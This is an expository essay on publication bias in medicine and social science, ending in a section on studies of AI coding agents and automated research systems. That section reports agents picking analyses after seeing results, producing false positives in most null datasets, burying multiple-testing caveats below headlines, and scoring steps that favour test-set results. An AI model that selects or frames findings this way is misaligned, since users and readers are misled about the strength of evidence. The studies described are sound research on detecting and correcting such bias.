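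Reviewers for the same journal later favoured the positive version of Emerson and colleagues' fabricated trial. Warme and Wolf worked on both that experiment and Lynch's study. Senn argues that such experiments are easy to reconcile with equal acceptance rates under the P hypothesis but conflict with them under the Q hypothesis. The conflict is less severe than he suggests, because editors might discount biased reviewers' advice. Still, there is now evidence from one journal of similar acceptance rates, better null submissions and reviewers who favour positive results, the combination that Senn's account predicts.

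Medical trials elsewhere give Senn's argument less support. Van Lent and colleagues checked whether the null trials submitted to the eight journals they studied were larger, or more often involved several centres, than the other submissions. They found no difference, although both features raised the odds of acceptance. This counts against the idea that authors had sent only their best null trials, but the researchers did not score quality directly, and large trials can still be poorly done.

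Their data contain one hint in the other direction. Among trials with no industry involvement, the journals accepted 13 of 75 null papers (17%) and 14 of 138 positive ones (10%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if academics were selective about which null trials they submitted and editors had little preference, as in the second row of the table.

Another indirect check is to look at which journals publish null trials. *Positive Outcomes Influence the Rate and Time to Publication* compared journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite their articles. Among published trials in the later phases of drug testing, the median impact factor was 9.9 for trials with negative results and 6.0 for those with positive results. Authors may have been writing up only their best null trials, but editors with no preference could also have produced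 this pattern. The difference was not significant across all the published trials, and Dickersin and Chalmers cite earlier research that found significant results tended to appear in higher-impact journals.

### Whether good studies find more

Researchers have also disagreed about whether better studies are more likely to have positive results, which complicates the test further. Senn thought they were, because a larger and more careful trial is more likely to detect a real effect. Chalmers and Dickersin objected that substantial evidence contradicted this, citing research on how the design of randomised trials affects their results. Trials without proper safeguards, such as blinding, tend to report larger benefits. New treatments are also often no better than existing ones, and a good trial will then usually find no difference.

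Both mechanisms probably operate, so null studies could be better or worse than positive ones on average. If Chalmers and Dickersin are right, however, null studies are better before authors choose which studies to submit. An impartial journal that rewarded quality should then accept null studies at a higher rate, and equal acceptance rates would suggest a preference for positive results even if authors submitted every study they finished.

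The same point undermines Senn's use of Lynch and colleagues' result. The null manuscripts in that study may have been better because rigorous research finds fewer effects, not because authors held back the weaker ones. The higher quality of submitted null papers is therefore weak evidence that authors follow the P hypothesis, though it is evidence about editors if editors reward quality.

### Data that would separate the explanations

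Paul Silcocks, who reviewed Senn's reply, was surprised that more people had not studied how quality might distort the comparison of acceptance rates. An investigator would need to start with a list of finished studies, as the TESS audits did, and ask readers who cannot see the results to score each study's quality. Comparing the scores of submitted and unsubmitted null studies would show whether authors choose which studies to submit by quality, without assuming that positive and null studies were equally good.

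Acceptance rates would then help show where the bias comes from. If authors are more selective about submitting null studies than positive ones, and journals accept both at the same rate, the journals probably prefer positive results. If journals accept these null papers more often, authors may be guarding against a preference that is weak or no longer exists. If authors drop null studies regardless of quality and acceptance rates are equal, authors' loss of interest is the better explanation.

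It would also help to ask authors to estimate their chance of acceptance as soon as they have a result, before they decide whether to write it up, because people surveyed years later may rationalise their decisions. An investigator could then check whether, among studies of the same quality, authors with lower estimates are more likely to give up, and whether the estimates match how often journals accept such papers.

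Neither approach fully shows what would happen to the unsubmitted studies if authors submitted them, which Senn called the central issue. Finding out requires an experiment in which an investigator chooses abandoned null studies at random, pays the researchers to write and submit them, and does the same for positive studies with similar quality scores. In the worked example, journals would accept 30% of the middle-quality positive papers and 10% of the null ones, and about 60 papers of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the true rates were 15% and 10%, it would take nearly 700 of each.

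## What happened when journals or authors were given new rules

Paying researchers to revive abandoned studies would test the source of publication bias directly, but changes in the rules provide a rougher test. If a journal convincingly promises to judge null results fairly, authors who had expected rejection should submit more of them, but authors who had lost interest should not. Rules that bind authors can show how many null results become public when journals don't change their practices. However, other things usually change at the same time as the rules, which makes the effects of the rules hard to isolate.

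### The health economists' invitation

In February 2015 the editors of eight health economics journals issued an *Editorial statement on negative findings*. They said that well-designed studies of important problems had merit whether or not the results were statistically significant, and encouraged authors to submit them. They also promised to remind reviewers of this policy when inviting them. They wanted to give authors less reason to withhold good studies with null results, or to keep changing an analysis until it produced a positive result.

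Blanco-Perez and Brodeur (2019), in *Publication Bias and Editorial Statement on Negative Findings*, tested whether this worked. (Brodeur also led the study of the *Journal of Human Resources*.) They archived an analysis plan, then collected the main test statistics from 230 articles in five of the eight journals. For comparison they used the *Journal of Public Economics*, which they had named in the plan, and *Labour Economics*, which they added later. The table shows the share of tests significant at the 5% level.

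| Journals | Published before the statement | Submitted before, published after | Submitted and published after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health economics | 55.5% | 43.2% | 43.9% |
| Comparison | 47.1% | 53.8% | 53.0% |

Taking the last two columns together, the share fell by 11.9 percentage points in the health economics journals and rose by 6.1 points in the comparison journals. The main estimate is the difference between these changes, 18 points. Adjusting for the papers' subjects and other characteristics gives 17.4 points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 3 to 32. About a third of the 18 points comes from the rise in the comparison journals, which could be chance. If the share in the health economics journals would have stayed level without the new rules, the effect was closer to 12 points.

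The middle column is the most informative about cause. Authors submitted those papers before the statement, so it can't have prompted them to do so, yet the share of significant tests was already as low as in papers submitted just afterwards. Blanco-Perez and Brodeur infer that part of the fall came from a change in editors' preferences. Reviewers may have changed too, since editors were now reminding them of the policy. Authors could still have restored null estimates while revising, and nobody compared their first drafts with the published versions. But the timing fits the view that journals had been favouring significant results, a view that the records of submitted manuscripts could neither establish nor rule out.

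The editors may have changed their minds before they issued the statement, in which case the statement was partly a result of that change. Blanco-Perez and Brodeur checked whether the two groups of journals were already diverging in the previous year and found a difference of 0.9 points. But the standard error was 13 points, so the check could easily have missed a divergence as large as the effect.

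Authors seem to have responded later, if at all. Among health economics papers submitted in 2015 and 2016, 44% of tests were significant, compared with 36% among those submitted from 2017 on. The four-case example would predict such a delay if authors needed time to notice that journals had changed. Two co-editors told Blanco-Perez and Brodeur that they thought submissions with null results had risen somewhat, although neither had figures.

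Blanco-Perez and Brodeur examined 94 working papers, which economists circulate before journals accept them, to get closer to what authors were writing. The share of significant tests fell from 44% in 2014 to 38% in 2018. This part of the study was not in their plan and had no comparison group. These years also came after the first TESS audit, and the open science movement, which Moniz and colleagues credit for the narrower TESS gap, was growing. Health economists might therefore have changed their habits without any statement.

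These figures count tests, not studies. The average health economics article contained about 54 tests, so a paper with a significant main finding could lower the share of significant results by reporting more null estimates alongside it. Some of the fall may therefore reflect fuller reporting within papers rather than the publication of studies that would otherwise have stayed unpublished. Authors may also have sent the health economics journals null papers that they would otherwise have published elsewhere. The case supports the view that journals contribute to the bias, but it is weaker evidence of how many unwritten studies would be written up if journals changed.

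### Reviewing papers without their results

In result-blind review, reviewers and editors decide whether to accept a paper before seeing its results, so statistical significance can't influence their decision. An editor who only promises to ignore significance may still be influenced by it. Jacobs (2019) compares result-blind review with preregistration, in which researchers record their planned tests before they know how those tests will turn out.

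In *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*, Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016) describe a special issue of *Comparative Political Studies* that they edited, for which authors could submit either a plan for a study or a finished paper with the results removed. The editors received 19 submissions. One author withdrew a paper, and the editors rejected eight without sending them to reviewers. They sent the other ten to reviewers and accepted three.

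One of the three papers had a null main finding. Its experiment in the United Arab Emirates found no evidence that images of an authoritarian leader increase support for the regime. In the Retraction Watch interview *We're blinded by positive results. So what if we removed them?* (2016), Findley counted a second paper as partly null. He took this as a sign that wider use of the method would lead to more published null results. That is plausible, but three papers with no comparison group are very weak evidence for it.

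Some reviewers admitted that they usually relied on the strength of the findings and found strong ones more exciting. Many asked whether a null result would advance the debate. For many of the rejected papers, and even one of the accepted ones, they decided that it would not. They might think that the theory was implausible to begin with, or that the experiment was too far removed from the theory to test it.

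Part of this reluctance is reasonable. Too few participants or noisy measurements can hide a real effect. An author with a significant result can reply that the effect showed up anyway, but an author with a null result has to show that the study would have detected an effect if there had been one. Findley and colleagues point out that reviewers therefore have more possible flaws to worry about when a result is null. The Emirates paper includes additional tests to show that a small sample or poor measurement was unlikely to explain its finding.

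Hiding the results prevents reviewers from treating two outcomes of the same study differently, but they can still reject studies that would be dull if they found nothing. Authors may respond by choosing safer questions. Some of the special issue's editors welcomed more gradual testing of existing theories, while others feared that hiding results would discourage ambitious work.

The special issue cannot show whether authors or reviewers had kept null results out of print, because it restrained both. All three accepted papers came from researchers who had not yet seen their results when they submitted, so they had no null result to withhold. The issue was also a poor test of how many abandoned studies authors would bring out. Nine of the 19 submissions were plans for studies that nobody had carried out, and researchers who submitted finished work had to show that their results had not circulated.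 Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and, before the researchers collect data, commits to publishing the results, also restrain both authors and reviewers, so they cannot show which group was responsible either.

Another problem is getting authors to take part. In early figures from a trial of result-blind review at *BMC Psychology*, Button, Clark and colleagues reported that 28% were willing. Acceptance rates were no worse than the journal's average. The figures do not show whether the volunteers were authors with null results, who have the most to gain from hiding their results from reviewers.

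*Comparative Political Studies* did not keep the format. Findley told Retraction Watch that its editors did not intend to allow result-blind submissions as a regular option, although the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* planned to.

Journals could also set aside space for null results. In Senn's terms, this would raise an author's chance of acceptance, but a journal known for null results may offer a smaller reward. Findley and colleagues add that reviewers for such a journal might assume that every paper they received had weak results. Franco and colleagues recommended creating high-status outlets, which would raise the reward as well as the chance of acceptance. The health economics statement had this advantage because it came from established journals, whose average citations stayed stable afterwards.

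### Registering a trial and reporting its results

Medicine has gone further by placing duties on researchers and sponsors. In the United States, those running many drug and device trials must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. Journal publication within two years is only an ethical recommendation. *Exploring the publication gap in pediatric randomized clinical trials* reports that the European Union also requires sponsors to post results within 12 months, or six for trials in children.

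Registration and reporting rules address different problems. Registering a trial creates a public record of it, and if the entry names the main outcome before anyone knows the results, researchers cannot quietly replace that outcome with a more favorable one. But they can still register a trial and never report what it found. Requiring them to post results addresses this problem without relying on journals.

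*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) is the best-known evidence on registration. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

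Kaplan and Irvin think registration is the most likely explanation, because researchers could no longer choose their primary outcome after seeing the data. Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found significant benefits on cardiovascular outcomes other than the primary one. If researchers could still have made one of those the primary outcome, nearly half of these trials might have looked positive.

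Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. For example, reporting improved, as shown by the rise from 17% to 56% in the share of trials with a diagram accounting for their participants. Fewer effective new heart drugs may also have been available. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out the explanation that later trials more often compared new drugs with effective alternatives, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods.

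About half of the earlier trials on their list, but only four of the later ones, measured something intermediate, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery. Such measures may be easier to improve than survival, which could explain why the earlier trials found benefits more often. But leaving all of these trials out makes little difference, because 7 of the remaining 14 earlier trials found a benefit, compared with 1 of the remaining 21 later ones.

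A more serious problem is that registration was introduced in stages. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received funding before then, so researchers must have registered those 18 after they were under way. A 1997 law had already required registration for some drug trials, and Congress extended the requirement in 2007, after most of the 25 had been published. Registering a trial midway can still fix its primary outcome before anyone sees the results, but the comparison does not cleanly separate trials from before and after a new legal requirement.

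If registration did cause the change, this supports the view that many null results disappear during analysis, while researchers control the data. It doesn't explain why researchers had been choosing favourable outcomes, and one reason could have been to please journals. But journals published 22 null trials from the later period, so large, expensive trials could be published despite null results. Kaplan and Irvin found published results for 88% of the trials they looked up. A researcher with a small null study may have much less reason to expect a journal to accept it.

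### A duty to post results without a journal

Many sponsors and researchers fail to post trial results on a registry even though the law requires it and no editor can reject them. An FDA review found no posted results for 29.6% of the trials that were probably covered by the rules and past their deadline, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers to Report Clinical Trial* (2026). This suggests that fear of rejection is not the only reason results go unreported.

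On 30 March 2026 the FDA (2026) sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack legally required results. The agency was seeking voluntary compliance. Some recipients may have submitted results that had not yet passed the registry's quality checks.

These figures support the view that researchers and sponsors leave results unreported for reasons of their own, including workload and commercial interest, but they don't show that null results are more likely to be missing. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) recounts that Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the failure to report leaves positive outcomes over-represented. Testing that claim would require separate compliance rates for trials with positive and null results.

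The federal requirements also don't cover most of the more than 500,000 studies on the registry, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The exempt studies include observational studies and trials of behavioural treatments, so the dental clinic could test its text-message reminders, find no effect and leave the results unreported without breaking this law.

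### Whether everything should be published

All these reforms are based on the assumption that choosing what to publish by its results is harmful. The economists Alexander Frankel and Maximilian Kasy object that doing so can be right when time is limited, because readers of a journal that printed every finding might miss the ones that ought to change their minds.

Even so, readers' limited attention does not justify a general preference for significant results. A large trial showing that a popular treatment does nothing may deserve more attention than another trial showing that it works. The economists whom Chopra and colleagues surveyed did not reason this way, since they penalised null results more heavily when experts had predicted a large effect. The argument from limited attention also applies less to registries than to journals, because registries can make results available to specialists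 without taking up everyone else's time.

Heesen and Bright (2025), in *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists*, use a mathematical model in which each study estimates a true effect with a known standard error, and journals publish only estimates further from zero than some threshold. A reader who doesn't account for this selection will usually overestimate the effect. If reminders really reduced missed appointments by 2.2 percentage points, only about 17% of trials the size of the dental clinic's would find a significant difference, and the estimates from those significant trials would average more than 5 points.

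A reader who knows the rule can correct for it. If f(y | θ) is the chance density of observing y when the true effect is θ, the corrected likelihood is

L(θ) = f(y | θ) / Pr(|X| > k | θ)

The denominator is the chance that a study would be published if θ were the true effect. It is smallest when θ is zero, so dividing by it gives more weight to small effects. With enough published studies, a reader who uses this formula will reach the right answer even though the null results are missing.

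Such a reader might even prefer publication bias. Suppose she only needs to know whether a treatment helps or harms, and each study takes her a little time to read. An estimate very far from zero almost settles the question. Heesen and Bright prove that, however little time reading takes, she does better with one extreme result than with the full set of studies if the threshold for publication is high enough. The remaining risk of a mistake then matters less to her than the time it would take to read anything else.

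They regard this case as contrived. The size of an effect usually matters as well as its direction, so they also simulated readers who had to estimate the size. Publishing everything was best when reading cost nothing. In two of the four settings they present, it was best at every reading cost they considered. In the other two, the biased literature was better once the reading cost was high enough. Naive readers benefited from full publication over a wider range of costs than informed readers did.

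Scientists who understand publication bias perfectly may therefore not lose much from it. Heesen and Bright assume this understanding for the sake of argument and do not claim that real scientists have it. They worry more about what they call go-betweens, such as journalists and civil servants, who pass research on to the public or turn it into policy. These people rarely know enough about a field to correct for what is missing.

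This makes voluntary reform harder, because the researchers who would have to write up unexciting results or register their plans are not the people who would benefit most. Heesen and Bright see a case for compelling even well-informed scientists to comply, for example through mandatory preregistration. They don't recommend a policy, because someone would first need to weigh the costs and side effects. For instance, junior scientists could lose out if journals more readily agreed in advance to publish studies by researchers with established reputations.

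Voluntary reform is easier when authors also gain from it. The health economics editors offered authors with null results a better chance of publication in journals where they already wanted to appear, without asking any author to make a sacrifice. An author who doubts the offer can still decide not to write the paper, and would need to see null results published in those journals before changing their mind.

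## What AI research agents choose to report

Human authors who abandon a null result often say they expected journals to reject it. An AI system that analyses data on request has no career to protect, and researchers have tested several such systems with no reviewer involved. If the systems still favour significant results, fear of rejection can't be the immediate cause.

Most of the evidence concerns coding agents (language models that can read files and write and run programs), such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, regularly used a coding agent.

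An agent might report results selectively because the user asked for something impressive, because the software around the model scores finished experiments and keeps the best, or because training has made the model more likely to report significant findings. Each cause would need a different remedy, so it matters which of them an experiment can isolate.

### A trial in which nothing works

Gunsilius and colleagues invented a randomised trial of an employment support programme with 2,000 participants. They simulated nine outcomes, including employment, earnings, debt and psychological distress, at 6 and 12 months, so that the programme affected none of them. Any significant effect an agent reported was therefore a false positive.

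The agents were told that a team needed one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. They had to use regression to compare treated and untreated participants, but could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, which participants to include and what to adjust for.

An agent that fixed its analysis in advance would get a significant result about 5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported significant results for 97 of 99 datasets (98%). The rate was 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 74% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5.

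The individual analyses were mostly valid, and the false positives came from choosing what to report after seeing the results. When Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that Luna had written for a similar simulation and ran them on fresh data with no effects, 4.1 to 5.9% of the results were significant, about what a valid test should give.

Luna must have searched through subgroups or alternative models as well as outcomes, because picking the best outcome would not be enough to reach its rate. Nine outcomes at two dates give 18 simple comparisons. If these were independent, at least one would be significant by chance in 60% of datasets. The outcomes were related, so the true figure is lower.

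The request explains some of this selection. A team planning its next study might reasonably want the strongest lead in the data, and the researchers had asked the agents to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding. The selection does harm when a reader takes the p-value at face value. Gunsilius and colleagues did not run the same simulation with a neutral request, so they can't say how much of the selection came from the word "compelling". All four models received the same request, so the differences between them must come from the models or from the software that runs them.

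The experiment also provides little evidence about file drawers, because the agents had been told to deliver a finding, while the researchers in the TESS audits could leave a study unwritten. The agents could choose which analysis to present, so they are closer to an author who publishes a study and leaves out the disappointing outcomes.

Agents can also make a chance result sound plausible. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes Claude producing a "just-so" story for each spurious finding in a dataset of pure noise. This is a single anecdote, but a ready explanation would make such findings harder for a user to dismiss.

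### Replaying the agent

Researchers can rerun an AI agent from the same request with different data and see whether it makes the same choice about what to report, a test they can't run on a human author. Gunsilius and colleagues use such reruns to measure how much an agent's choice depends on the results, and then to correct the p-value it reports.

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports a result with a p-value of p, along with the program that produced it.
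2. The researchers draw many random subsamples, usually a tenth of the data, and run that program on each. They call a subsample favourable if its p-value is p or lower and unfavourable if it is higher. (These are plain names for what the paper calls the tail and the body.)
3. They give fresh copies of the agent the original request, each with one subsample. The copies don't know that they are replays or what the first agent chose.
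4. After a copy has committed to an analysis, it sees a description of the original one and judges whether both test the same hypothesis with the same statistical model.
5. The researchers calculate a₁, the share of copies that chose the original analysis on favourable subsamples, and a₀, the share that chose it on unfavourable ones.

The selection multiplier λ is then

λ = a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

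and the corrected p-value is p × λ. If there is no real effect, a fraction p of datasets will be favourable, so the denominator is the agent's overall chance of choosing this analysis. The multiplier compares its chance of choosing the analysis on favourable data with that overall chance. An agent that pays no attention to the results has a multiplier of 1, and its p-value stands.

To see why multiplying works, suppose there is no real effect and an analysis gives a p-value of 0.05 or less in 5% of datasets. Readers see only the datasets for which the agent reported that analysis. If datasets with p-values of 0.05 or less are twice as likely as the average dataset to lead to a report, they make up 10% of what readers see, so a reported p-value of 0.05 should be treated as 0.10.

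Selection can matter even when it is mild and unintentional. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reports an analysis with probability 1 − p, where p is the analysis's p-value, and otherwise reports a different one. For instance, it would report an analysis with a p-value of 0.30 in 70% of cases. This mild preference for low p-values nearly doubles the false positive rate among reported results, from 5% to 9.75%.

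The subsamples have to look like real datasets because agents notice when something is odd. In early trials, the agents spent part of their time trying to reconcile the smaller dataset with a codebook that still gave the original sample size. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore updated the codebook for each replay and never included the same participant twice in one subsample.

They first tested the method on a simple selection rule that picked the smallest of six p-values 80% of the time and a random one otherwise, so that they could calculate the right answer exactly. With 100 replays on each kind of subsample, the corrected test reached the same decision as the exact calculation in 98% of 400 datasets. In Luna's analyses of the employment trial, the correction cut the false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. The median multiplier was 19 among the analyses for which they could estimate one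 properly.

The correction takes a lot of computation, though, with 640 replays for each analysis. Luna rarely chose the original analysis again, doing so on 10.1% of favourable subsamples and 0.31% of unfavourable ones. For 19 of the 99 datasets, no replay matched the original analysis, so there is no estimate and the result counts as not significant.

The method also misses real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect in 79% of datasets, while the replay test gave a significant result in 49.5%. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. The replay test gave fewer significant results partly because Luna sometimes chose an outcome that the programme had not affected.

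The correction depends on agents describing their analyses accurately and behaving similarly on a small subsample and on the full data. It also assumes that the user wrote the request without looking at the data and did not revise it afterwards. A user who keeps asking for another specification until the result looks better is engaging in conventional p-hacking, which replaying the agent will not reveal.

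### Results on real data

An agent might behave differently with simulated data than with real data, so Gunsilius and colleagues took data from three published economics studies. In two they shuffled which participants counted as treated, and in the third they added an imaginary treatment. Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of the 102 resulting datasets. After correction the rate was 5.9%.

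They then tested questions whose true answers are unknown. In one test, they gave Luna survey data on 154,921 people in 46 countries, along with a request from a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank. The researcher was preparing a brief on immigration and public support for welfare, and wanted to lead with "the most compelling finding".

Luna first limited its search to six questions about welfare. After running the first regression, it described the remaining ones as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". It then chose the question about helping the unemployed because it had "the clearest negative estimate". On that question, support was lower in countries with a larger share of immigrants (p = 0.0123).

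In the replays, Luna chose this analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, which gives

λ = 0.158 / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) = 2.42

Despite its stated restraint, Luna was therefore 2.42 times as likely as it was overall to choose the analysis when the result looked at least as significant as in the full data. The corrected p-value is about 0.030, so the finding remains significant. This estimate is less reliable than those from the simulations, because the method's guarantees apply to large samples and each subsample here contained 16 of the 46 countries.

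A pro-immigration think tank would hardly want this result, but Luna led with it in 13 of 20 further runs on the full data, and in 11 of 20 when the request came from people who wanted less immigration. Its choice depended on the strength of the evidence and apparently not on the client's politics. This is closer to the preference for significant results attributed to journals than to a sponsor's preference for convenient ones.

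The other test used a 1994 study of the minimum wage by David Card and Alan Krueger, who surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum. Gunsilius and colleagues asked the agents for the "most statistically compelling finding" they could justify. Luna found that the increase had raised employment by about three workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. The correction raised the p-value to 0.043, with an upper confidence bound of 0.052, which made the evidence of an effect borderline.

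| Agent | Significant results when no effect exists | Selection multiplier, minimum-wage data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 1.72 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 1.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | about 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | – |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not select its result here. Its stated reason for not leading with the most compelling one was that choosing the smallest p-value "from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Its multiplier was still only 1.01 when the researchers disguised the data, which suggests that it was not just repeating a known analysis, although it mentioned Card and Krueger's study in 18.7% of its logs.

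Yet the same model reported false positives in 74% of the simulated trials. Perhaps it took "most statistically compelling" as more of an invitation to p-hack than "compelling, defensible", or perhaps a familiar research design offered an obvious default. The two tasks differ in too many ways to tell. A good record on one task is weak evidence about how a model will behave on another.

In the minimum-wage replays, whether a result was significant depended most on how Luna measured employment and whether it adjusted for the restaurant chain. Luna chose each option at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result, and one of them 12.6 times as often. It also had ordinary defaults, such as full-time-equivalent employment excluding managers, which it used 39% of the time even when another measure would have given a smaller p-value.

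An AI reviewer judged 98.5% of these analyses methodologically sound. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes between being unable to find the truth and letting something other than the evidence shape the conclusion. Checking an agent's methods can catch the first problem but will usually miss the second, because an agent can choose among several sound methods based on the results they give, and any of them would pass.

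### Warnings below the headline

The agents did not conceal this searching. In the simulated trials, Sol, Sonnet and Opus typically ran more than 300 tests by their own count, and they adjusted nearly all of their significant findings for that number. Luna adjusted 58% of its findings.

But no agent gave the adjusted figure as the p-value of its finding. Depending on the agent, the opening of the report included that figure for only 7 to 25% of significant findings, and 31 to 85% of reports opened without giving any concrete reason to doubt the result. The psychology papers that Franco and colleagues checked left out the unfavourable outcomes altogether, so readers of the agents' reports are better off, at least if they read past the summary.

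Agents' own adjustments can also be too severe. In the minimum-wage test, Sol counted 26 specifications and used a standard correction that in effect multiplied its p-value by 26, from 0.027 to 0.70. That penalty suits an agent that reports the best result from 26 unrelated tests. But Sol often chose this analysis anyway, and the replay method raised the p-value only to 0.053.

The number of tests Sol counted also varied between runs on different subsamples, from 6 to 194, so the size of the penalty depended partly on how long it happened to search. A user who relied on these adjustments might dismiss a real effect after one run and accept it after another.

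### Changing the instruction

To find out what effect the instruction has, researchers need to vary it while keeping the agent and the data the same. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues did this in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT 5.5. Both models are older than the ones Gunsilius and colleagues mainly tested. The agents had to judge whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human research teams had already analysed.

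Each agent did the task 20 times with each of three versions of the request. One was neutral, and another told the agent it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support. The third, the confirmatory version, told it to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, neutral | Codex, confirmatory |
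|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates significantly supporting the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs concluding that the hypothesis was supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief made little difference. Claude Code found support in 5 of 20 runs and Codex in 4, but these increases could easily be due to chance. The confirmatory instruction greatly changed Claude Code's conclusions but barely changed its estimates, and it had little clear effect on Codex. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias is in interpretation rather than estimation.

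That conclusion needs some care, because they counted every model an agent ran, whether or not the agent relied on it. An agent could run much the same models as before, base its conclusion on the favourable ones and still produce this pattern. Gunsilius and colleagues looked only at the finding that an agent put forward. Both studies are therefore consistent with an agent that runs many models and then chooses which results to emphasise.

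Alizadeh and colleagues attribute most of Claude Code's change to missing decision rules. Under the neutral request, 11 of its 20 plans included a rule for what would count as support, such as a certain number of significant estimates. Under the confirmatory request, only 8 did. At least 10 of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule found support, compared with 2 of the 9 neutral runs without one.

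Judging by their own figures, this is probably only part of the explanation. Claude Code found support in 18 confirmatory runs, so at least 6 of the 8 confirmatory runs that stated a rule must have found it. Under the neutral request, none of the 11 runs with a rule found support. Some of the confirmatory rules were probably easier to satisfy, since strict rules that counted significant estimates appeared in six neutral plans and only two confirmatory ones. Requiring an agent to write down a rule may therefore do little good if the agent has already been told which answer to find.

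Codex may also have been less resistant to the confirmatory request than it seems. Under that request, the share of its estimates that significantly contradicted the hypothesis fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the request did not influence its choice of models, but a drop is what we would expect if it had. With only 20 runs in each condition, the drop could also be due to chance.

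An agent's response to a user's politics seems to depend heavily on the model. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an experiment by Jiacheng Miao, Jonathan Pritchard and James Zou that gave agents views for or against immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found significant effects that matched their assigned views. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none did. Luna thus did not respond to an assigned opinion, but it still produced false positives almost every time someone asked it for a compelling finding.

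### A scoring step that rewards good results

Some AI research systems run a whole project, from idea to finished paper, and use a built-in scoring step to decide which experiments to report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both work mainly on machine learning, where a positive result usually means a high score rather than a low p-value.

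Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit a model to the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions, and keep the test data for a final check. If they instead choose the version with the best test score, that score tends to be too high, for the same reason that the best of many p-values is too low.

Luo and colleagues found that the scoring step in both systems had access to the test results. It systematically favoured experiments that did well on the test data, even when their training or validation results were weak. They compared this to p-hacking, because the system selects favourable outcomes after the results are known.

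A researcher who sees poor training results alongside an excellent test score should suspect a mistake or luck. Someone who reads only the finished paper might never learn of the mismatch. Luo and colleagues found this kind of selection easier to detect with the system's logs. They tested each kind of fault separately and varied only the relevant feature, so this result concerns the scoring step, not the wording of a request.

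This kind of selection can happen even when no user asks for impressive findings. Developers decide what information the scoring step has access to, and they could hide the test scores until the system has made its choice. A better-behaved language model might not solve the problem if the software around it still had it pick the experiment with the best score.

Luo and colleagues found favouritism in only some of the behaviours they tested. They built their tasks from sequences of coloured shapes governed by hidden rules, so that the systems could not have memorised the answers. Neither system trained its models on the test data, and neither appeared to choose performance measures because they were flattering. When choosing datasets, the systems tended to pick ones with strong published scores or the first few on the list. They sometimes created new datasets or used only part of the data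 without saying so in the paper.

Both systems date from 2025, and the agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested are much newer. Current systems may score their experiments differently, but the same weakness could remain in any system that has access to its final scores before it selects what to report.

### Habits learned in training

No experiment has yet isolated the effect of habits learned in training, though the runs in which Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents a neutral request come closest. Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 10% of those runs and Codex in 15%, compared with 8 of 72 human teams (11%), so neither agent showed a clear tendency to claim more than people did. But the hypothesis came from a well-known study that had found little support for it, and the agents could search the web, so they may have known which answer to expect.

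The gap between 54% and 98% in the simulated trials suggests that training matters, because all four models received the same data and request, but it doesn't show which part of training is responsible. Models learn from a published literature in which positive results are over-represented, and may have learned that a finding means a significant difference. Later training, in which developers reward answers that people or other models rate highly, could have the same effect, particularly if the ratings come from reviewers of research papers.

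A better test would use versions of the same model saved before and after each stage of training. Researchers would give every version the same neutral question and data with no real effects, run it in the same software, and tell it that "no effect found" was an acceptable answer. If false positives became more common after a particular stage, that stage would be the likely cause. Outside researchers can't easily do this with commercial models, because developers rarely release the earlier versions.

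## When reviewers' scores are the agent's reward

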